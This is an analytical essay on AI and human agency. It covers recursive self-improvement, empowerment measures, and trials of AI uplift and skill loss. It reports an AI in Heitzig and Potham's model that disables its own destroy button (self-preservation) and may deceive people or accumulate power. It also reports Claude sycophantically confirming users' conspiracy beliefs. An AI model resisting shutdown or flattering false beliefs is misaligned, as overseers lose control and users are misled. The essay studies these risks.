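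Unreliability is another source of delay. Narayanan's research group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can safely give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, it is almost useless without supervision. Narayanan said in the keynote that an agent can for now have any two of three properties: general-purpose, automated and suitable for high stakes. He hopes reliability will improve, which would weaken this barrier but not a law requiring human sign-off.

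### What happened in software engineering

Programming is the best test so far, because coding agents are very capable and engineers adopted them quickly. In a Substack note from September 2026, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier, people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off.

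*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, explains this by dividing the work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver a product they have tested and can answer for. AI has greatly reduced the work in the middle layer. Among 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases.

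Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it used to take a quarter of an engineer's time and is now eight times faster. The whole job then takes 78% as long as before, so a team can release 28% more. Even instant coding would add only 33%, because the other three quarters of the work would remain. This is only a rough check, since eight times as many lines is not quite the same as eight times the speed. The argument also depends on AI not taking over much of the other work. If AI made coding instant and took over half of the deciding and delivering as well, output would rise to more than two and a half times the old level.

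On this account, the engineer's new role is like a crane operator's, who does no heavy lifting but decides where the load goes. The comparison works only if the operator understands the crane. In a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers volunteered to share, code that people accepted without supervising or reviewing the agent introduced security flaws at nine times the human-only rate. In the keynote, Narayanan also warned of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for work they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He tries to master a task before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and methods. Most employees probably can't set aside that much time, so their employers will largely determine whether they keep their skills.

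### Human bottlenecks and the closed loop

Narayanan's September note responded to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's AI research AI now performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the main figure, which was that Claude led about a quarter of the work. Some readers took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace. Narayanan thinks they were treating several distinct developments as one. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress need not mean recursive self-improvement, and even that need not lead to an explosion.

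On the chart, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every task people can clearly specify, people will be needed for the hard-to-formalise work in between. He considers this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". He argues that people don't have to supervise every task, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points and developers invest in human understanding. More capable AI then need not reduce people's collective agency. For example, the housing office could let its assistant write every letter while the clerks and the council kept meeting to decide how strictly to read the hardship rule.

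Narayanan makes an exception for "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people, which he thinks could upset the balance of agency between people and AI. He thinks regulators would do better to target this process than to rely on compute thresholds, and he quotes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise accepts that such self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

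Narayanan did say in the keynote that he wasn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, but he was mainly answering the fear that a laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. A self-improving system would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and could not predict the weather a year ahead. These limits would slow its effects on the rest of the world, but they would do little to help the company's researchers understand what they were building.

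Outsiders can't easily tell how close the loop is to closing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. So even if Anthropic's staff have enough points at which to intervene, the public can't check this. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) instead propose the goal of building AI specifically to do research with people, so that both improve. Narayanan ended his keynote with a similar hope for "co-superintelligence".

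### Could AI do the remaining work too?

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If it can, there will be no jobs left for people, almost by definition. theahura has yet to hear a good reason why any particular task should be beyond AI, and suggests a general method: pay people to record themselves doing the task, then train the next model on the recordings. Deciding and delivering are also tasks, so this argument addresses the weak point in the software argument.

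*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues in reply that people can choose to keep humans accountable through law, policy and shared norms, even if the technical barriers disappear. But this moves the essay from predicting that people will remain necessary to recommending that they remain in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor openly combine the two, presenting "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. If AI could do all the work, only the prescription would protect people, and it would have to withstand competition from firms that saved money by ignoring it.

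Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point out that Waymo was the most careful maker of self-driving cars and did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a crash is easy to see and to blame on someone, whereas a company that gradually lost the ability to overrule its own AI might report excellent profits for years, as Kulveit and colleagues worry. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be greatest.

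Narayanan agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about where this could lead. In the keynote he said a future in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would already be dystopian, even if the systems behaved well. They disagree about how likely people are to prevent it. Narayanan thinks people can prevent it through politics, and that treating it as inevitable means giving up too early.

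Critics also object to treating a person and an AI as a single unit, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Eventually the programs became so strong that their human partners contributed nothing. Speed can't fully explain such cases, since AI has also overtaken people at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task with no time limit. Although biologists add nothing to the accuracy of these predictions, having them does seem to make biologists more powerful, but only because they still decide what to do with the results.

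### Has progress been too fast for this view?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. At least one of Narayanan's judgements now looks wrong. In July he thought language models were "nowhere close" to the great feats of scientific creativity, but AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics and physics that specialists had failed to solve for years.

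One reply is that tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that AI should manage, as projected from benchmarks, with internal records from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is worthwhile because such results can go out of date within months.

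Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that the speed of deployment matters more than the speed of progress in methods. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capability to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI changes society. This is a good answer for hospitals and law firms, but it works less well for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training it. Slow organisational change also does little to hinder criminals. GLM 5.3 could build its attacks on Firefox without anyone first redesigning a factory or retraining a workforce. Slow adoption may therefore delay many of AI's benefits longer than it delays some of its harms.

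### Measuring a person's control in bits

The argument about chess and proteins ran together how good an AI is at a task and how much say a person has over the result. Formal empowerment makes it possible to separate them. It is the largest mutual information that can exist between a person's actions, A, and the states of the world that result, S:

formal empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

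H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an onlooker's uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains after the onlooker learns what the person did. The difference is how much the person's action reveals about the outcome. "Max" means the calculation uses the mixture of actions that makes this difference largest, so the result describes what the person could do, regardless of what she normally does.

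Suppose a tenant is behind on her rent. On her own, she can move out or borrow the money to pay. If both are equally likely, an onlooker has one bit of uncertainty before seeing her choice and none after, so her formal empowerment is 1 bit. An AI assistant then tells her about two more options, a hardship appeal and a payment plan, and offers to prepare whichever she chooses. She can now reach four outcomes, so her formal empowerment is 2 bits.

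Another equally capable assistant could prepare any of the four, but it chooses the payment plan itself and files it whatever she says. Nothing she does can change the outcome, so her formal empowerment is 0. This is true even if the payment plan is the best option and she would have picked it herself.

| The tenant's situation | Uncertainty before her choice | Uncertainty after it | Formal empowerment |
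|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Assistant opens two more options | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| The same, but 10% of her choices go wrong | 2 bits | 0.63 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Assistant settles the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant settles it unless she switches it off | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |

The assistant's ability and the tenant's control can vary separately. Both assistants can bring about the same four outcomes, but one leaves her with 2 bits of control and the other with none. A more capable assistant could increase her control by offering her more options, or reduce it by taking more decisions away from her. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about research. They argue that too much work now goes into automation, and that developers can aim to help people and teams do more instead of automating everything.

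The tenant's control also depends on reliability. In the third row, one choice in ten goes wrong and leads at random to one of the other three outcomes. If about one in five went wrong, she would have no more control with four options than she had with two reliable ones. In the last row, the assistant has an off switch. She can accept the payment plan, or turn the assistant off and either move out or pay, which gives her three outcomes and more control than she had alone. But this assumes that she still knows how to manage without the assistant. If she has forgotten, or the landlord now accepts only AI-written applications, switching it off gives her no further options.

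### A fairer measure of human power

Formal empowerment also counts outcomes that nobody wants, so an assistant could raise the tenant's score by letting her choose among a thousand fonts for her appeal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace this count with a measure of how well people can attain goals they might have. They intend an AI system to use this measure as its objective, so that it would act to increase human power over the long run.

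Their AI doesn't try to learn what a particular person wants, since people's goals change and are hard to identify. It considers a wide range of possible goals, and for each one estimates the person's chance of reaching it, C, reduced a little for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

If the person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, this measure equals log₂ k, the same as formal empowerment in the tenant's simple case. The exponent ζ, which must be above 1, gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

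The estimate of C depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect others to do. Drivers can reach their destinations because each expects the others to keep to the same side of the road. An AI that broke this convention would reduce everyone's chances of arriving, so Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to favour following useful social norms. Because the model allows for mistakes, the AI also asks for confirmation. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI does best to act only after the person confirms the order once.

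People also make mistakes when they have too many options, so the AI should limit the menu. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a higher β means that the person chooses more accurately and ζ is a parameter that somebody has to choose. Someone who picks the option she wants 95% of the time from a menu of two has a β of about 3. With ζ = 2, the formula gives her about 19 options, but the same model of behaviour implies that she would get what she wanted only about 53% of the time. With ζ = 5, she would have about five options and succeed 83% of the time. Most people would surely prefer the shorter menu, so much depends on the value chosen for ζ.

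To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham give priority to those who have least:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

If one person has 3 bits of power, another has 1, and ξ = 1, an extra bit for the stronger person raises the total, P, by 0.15, while an extra bit for the weaker one raises it by 0.74. The formula also protects a person's last real choice. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one, however large, can make up for reducing the other to zero. A higher ξ extends this protection, so that at ξ = 2 even unlimited gains for three others would not be enough. Other formulas spread the AI's concern over time and make it cautious about uncertain results.

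Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. This is instrumental convergence again, even though the system's only goal is to increase human power. A city that relied on such a system might be unable to get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, and that it might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. They suggest adjustments for some of these effects, and say that independent researchers need to attack the whole approach to find its faults. So far they have worked it out only for small theoretical cases.

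Any measure of this kind leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by human agency. It gives no credit for a good outcome in itself, so a tenant who keeps her home but had no say scores zero. It takes people's possible goals as given, so an assistant could talk the tenant into wanting something else without reducing her score, as long as her options stayed open. It also doesn't directly value skill. A clerk who can write a refusal only with the assistant's help scores as well as one who could write it alone, unless the AI's model includes the chance that the assistant will fail, which Heitzig and Potham add only as an optional adjustment. Their main formula adds up the power of individuals, although they mention that it could also count what groups can achieve. Without that change, the clerks' weekly argument about the hardship rule would count only for what it let each of them achieve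 separately.

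## Experiments that give people AI and measure what they can do

A few research teams have switched off people's AI assistants to test what they can do alone, and others have measured how much more people get done while using AI. Only the first kind of experiment can distinguish a clerk who can write a refusal alone from one who can write it only with help, because their work looks the same while the assistant is running.

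The most informative studies choose at random who gets the AI. Suppose a housing office instead offers an assistant to anyone who wants it, and the clerks who accept answer twice as many letters as the rest. Those clerks may already have been faster, or had simpler cases. Random assignment would spread the fast clerks and the simple cases about evenly between the groups, so a difference too large to be luck would have to come from the assistant. But this holds only for the groups as they were assigned. If researchers later drop some people, or compare clerks who chose to use the assistant in different ways, the original differences between people can again affect the results.

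Researchers also need to measure both uplift and unassisted performance, because a trial that measures only uplift can miss a decline in how well people perform without AI.

### When the answers disappear

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took both measurements in three experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 adults recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, some as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so Liu and colleagues treat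 a skip as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The second experiment repeated this with more people and a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives results for the final three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: had AI earlier / never had it | Skipped: had AI earlier / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
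| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment almost certainly exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, including a few who failed an attention check, so the AI group kept its weakest members. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared and based exclusions on that result. They also gave the other group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Luck would not easily explain a gap that size, but it could easily explain the difference in skipping. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that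 they do worse, and it comes mainly from the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later got 65% right alone, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who had AI but said they hadn't used it at all got 89%. An AI they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy questions didn't reveal. Those who used it for answers may have been less skilled or less motivated. Liu and colleagues accept that this comparison doesn't establish a cause.

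Participants without AI spent the session practising and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while most of those with AI practised much less. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiment probably shows missed practice, and perhaps a change of mood, rather than the loss of an existing skill, which is what happened to the housing clerk. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting, but they haven't tested this.

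### One model, two tutors

In the fractions experiments, people chose whether to ask for hints or answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the researchers made that choice. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in maths classes at a high school in Turkey. According to the news site PsyPost, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session the pupils practised, then sat an exam without any help.

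One group practised with only their notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions written with teachers' input. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes it as guiding pupils with hints instead of giving answers directly.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. GPT Tutor held back the answers, but teachers had also helped to prepare it, which presumably explains part of its better results. This makes it harder to tell how much holding back the answers helped.

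This trial confirms half of what the use-dependent view predicts about design. GPT-4 harmed pupils' unassisted performance under the first design, but under the second it left them no better at maths than a textbook did. A smaller trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), had more encouraging results. It gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. People learned more with ChatGPT's hints than with none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given the tutors' hints. ChatGPT may have done better in this trial because it was compared with no help, which is easier to beat than a textbook and notes.

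An earlier version of the Turkish paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often copied solutions from GPT Base and didn't notice that they were learning less. They therefore had no reason to change their habits. Bastani and colleagues argue that learning less matters even for people who expect to always have AI, because AI makes mistakes that its users have to be able to find.

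### Help that leaves some of the work

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help. Their 124 participants worked on puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help from a simulated AI that was always right, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. A solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money.

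People asked the AI for help about twice as often when help was cheap as when it was expensive. Between the first and last phases, people with no AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help replacing practice, but the evidence is weak. If cheap help had no effect, a shortfall that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence may be weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower.

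People who spent a larger share of their time working independently before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests they made didn't predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. Participants chose how long to try on their own, so more motivated people may have both tried longer and learned more.

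Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, went further and built assistance whose purpose is to preserve skill. Their system helps people drive, so it is quite unlike a chatbot. In ordinary blended assistance, the computer's steering might count for 80% and the driver's for 20% all the way round a track. The driver may then take credit for a good corner that the computer steered. Srivastava and colleagues first estimate how much a driver could learn at each point:

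learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

If the driver would do equally well either way, there is little to learn there, because that part is too easy or too hard. The system steers people towards the places where they can learn most, subject to driving well, and then gives them more control when they arrive. With learnability rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the computer's share of the control is

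share = usual share × (1 − learnability)

If the computer usually does 80% of the driving, it would do 72% on an easy straight with a learnability of 0.1, but only 20% at an instructive bend with a learnability of 0.75. Both ratings are invented.

Srivastava and colleagues tried this with 60 people in driving simulators, half racing and half parallel parking. The racers drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Those who practised with the new system improved their lap times about five times as much as those with blended assistance. People who practised alone cut their lap times the most, but they had more than twice as many collisions, and their driving improved less in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's. In parking, the new system did best overall, but its advantage was clear mainly when drivers started from an angle they hadn't practised. With ten people per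 group and several measures of skill, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

In the designs that weakened people, the AI could finish the task while the person did nothing. GPT Tutor, the puzzle assistant and the driving system all left the person a part that the AI wouldn't do. The school trial is the best evidence that this difference is what matters, because it assigned pupils to tutors at random. However, even the better designs mostly matched practising alone, and improved on it mainly during practice. People may also not want them. Most participants in the second fractions experiment took the answers when they could. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which analyses records from a large learning platform, suggests that many students do the same.

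### Faster work, and people who won't work without AI

Workplace trials mostly measure how people perform while using AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collects the main results. In a randomised trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster. Cui and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 26% in field experiments inside companies, and by more for recent hires. Noy and Zhang found large time savings in professional writing, mainly among less skilled writers. A trial with consultants found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. All of these studies tested early tools that completed text or answered questions but could not work through a project on their own.

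In an early 2025 METR experiment, by contrast, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Fortune reports that there were 16 programmers and that they expected AI to speed them up.

That August, METR began a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 new recruits, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found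 a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger than the one it measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed the work where AI helps most. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

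METR attributes this reluctance mainly to developers expecting bigger gains from AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If the developers are right about the gains, refusing to work without AI is sensible. But people might also refuse because unaided work has come to feel unbearable, as Liu and colleagues suspect, and the trial can't distinguish between these reasons. The problem will probably get worse as AI improves, since experiments on unassisted performance need people who are willing to work without AI.

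### Uplift at a dangerous task

The same method can also measure abilities that most people would rather others didn't have. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

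Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. But the trial was too small to rule out a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

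The finer measurements lean towards a modest uplift. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimate from all the tasks combined that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic reported a doubling or tripling for models of that time. Only the doubling falls within this range, although the two sets of tasks were different.

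The effect may have been small partly because novices couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, and partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more didn't do better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

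The AI of 2025 did little to help beginners acquire these skills, which is reassuring about danger but disappointing about empowerment, because the same skills are used in medicine. A novice who only copied the AI's instructions would lose the ability when the developer cut off access, but one who had learned from them would keep it. So designing AI to teach rather than give answers, which protects pupils' learning, could make a would-be attacker more dangerous. Trials of harmful uplift should probably also measure what participants can do without AI. A trial like this one tests what an amateur can do with a model more directly than the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves in biology.

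### What changes with a stronger model

Most of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether people gain or lose more as models improve. A few vary the model. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers one of 13 language models or none. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and other professionals graded the results out of seven. Having a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, because people finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models cut the time tasks took by about 8%.

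Quality did not follow the same pattern. Merali also graded what the models produced by themselves on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. These are the approximate averages:

| Who did the work | AI alone | Person with that AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to 6 | 4.3 |

People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse, so the final work was of similar quality whichever model they used. Merali suggests that they settled for work that seemed good enough. But a grade of five or more doubled their pay, so they gave up money by stopping at 4.3. Perhaps they couldn't recognise work much better than their own. That would be a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people working with AI to stay ahead of AI alone and rely on people to check and direct it. One trial of short office tasks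 is limited evidence, but few results bear so directly on their claim.

An earlier experiment with the same main title found different results for translation. Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no model. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones. So better models can improve the quality of people's work, at least in some tasks.

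In the office trial, people took about 6% less time with models trained on ten times as much compute, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, a split that is correspondingly uncertain. Training compute may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model helps the person using it.

The newest comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave people one of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so METR didn't have to find people willing to work without it. But this means the experiment doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with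 no AI, and it was only a pilot on a single task.

There is much less evidence on how a model's strength affects learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled the results of many studies and found no significant difference between model versions, even though GPT-4 is clearly better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. The studies differed in their students and subjects, which could have hidden an effect. A more likely explanation, which the paper offers, is that coursework rarely requires more than the older model can do.

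For the same reason, the fractions and puzzle results should still hold with stronger models. Both experiments gave people an assistant that already had the right answers, so a stronger model couldn't have given more accurate ones. But a stronger model does widen the range of work that people can hand over. In 2023 a pupil could use AI to avoid practising algebra, and now a programmer can use it to avoid practising most of a day's work. If the gradual view is right, unassisted performance should fall in each new area as AI becomes good enough to take it over. Testing this would mean giving people models of different strengths and then taking them away, and none of these experiments does both.

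### Short sessions and single people

After sessions of about 15 minutes, Liu and colleagues took the AI away and tested people minutes later. The effect might disappear by the next morning or build up with daily use. The school trial was longer but covered only about 15% of a course. Even the eight-week biology trial was short compared with the years it takes people to learn a profession or lose its skills.

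Newer models have also come out since these trials. The school trial used GPT-4, and the office trial allowed only text chat, with little access to the tools that agents now use. The biology trial began before GPT-5 came out. METR's studies suggest how quickly a finding can become outdated. They found a slowdown for the original 16 developers, then, within about a year, a probable speed-up for the ten who came back.

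All the trials also measured individuals, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a firm more productive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools, though adoption wasn't randomized. Programmers wrote more code, but when they used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. As a result, firms' output rose by less than the programmers' own.

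Collective say is even harder to study one person at a time. In the housing office, researchers could time every clerk and not notice that the clerks had stopped holding the weekly meeting where they argued about the hardship rule. To detect that change, researchers would have to randomly assign whole offices to have the assistant or not, then return a year later to see who was deciding how to interpret the rule.

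## Records of how people use AI, and of employment

Records of ordinary use can cover millions of people over several years, far more than any of these trials. But nobody chose at random who would use AI, so researchers need a comparison that can stand in for random assignment, and some comparisons do this much better than others.

### How a conversation can disempower someone

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were Anthropic researchers at the time, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had ties to both the product and the gradual view.

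They set out to measure what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade him that the forest is only scrub. It might press him to put jobs above wildlife, although wildlife matters more to him. Or he might understand the facts and know his priorities, but send a public comment drafted by the AI that doesn't express his position.

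This definition concerns what happens to a person on one occasion, not what he is able to do. The man in the example could still write his own comment next time. Someone can also lose a skill without being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where she wants to go with GPS. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgement.

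By this standard, the housing clerk who can no longer write a refusal from memory has lost nothing important, as long as the assistant's letters express the decisions she would have made. But the loss matters if she can no longer tell whether the assistant has interpreted the hardship rule correctly, because she may then believe false things about a tenant's case. People often check work with the same knowledge they would use to do it, so in practice it is hard to lose the ability to do the work without also losing the ability to check it. The Turkish pupils who copied solutions from GPT-4 were also poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

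### Possible harm and observed harm

The researchers analyzed the 1.5 million conversations with Clio, a tool in which AI models sort conversations and people see only totals and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it, depending on it, or being vulnerable, for instance during a mental health crisis. The software then grouped similar cases, and a model summarized each group.

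These ratings mostly describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls her patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his illness, so she could easily disempower him, but she does so only if she acts against what he considers his own interests. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend has handed over something personal, but a reader can't tell from the transcript whether he would stand by the messages.

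Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300.

The researchers had Claude search the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Claude found signs of actual false beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. It found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. Some users had come to believe in conspiracies against them and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them kept believing in the conspiracies. Others had sent a partner or relative a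 message that the AI had written and regretted it immediately, with typical complaints such as "It wasn't me".

The falsehoods more often came from users than from Claude. A user would bring Claude a suspicion and ask for support, and Claude would agree, sometimes with a capitalised "CONFIRMED". The user then built on the answer and asked again.

Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to say so. But classification errors could make the figures too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation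 in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of them. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

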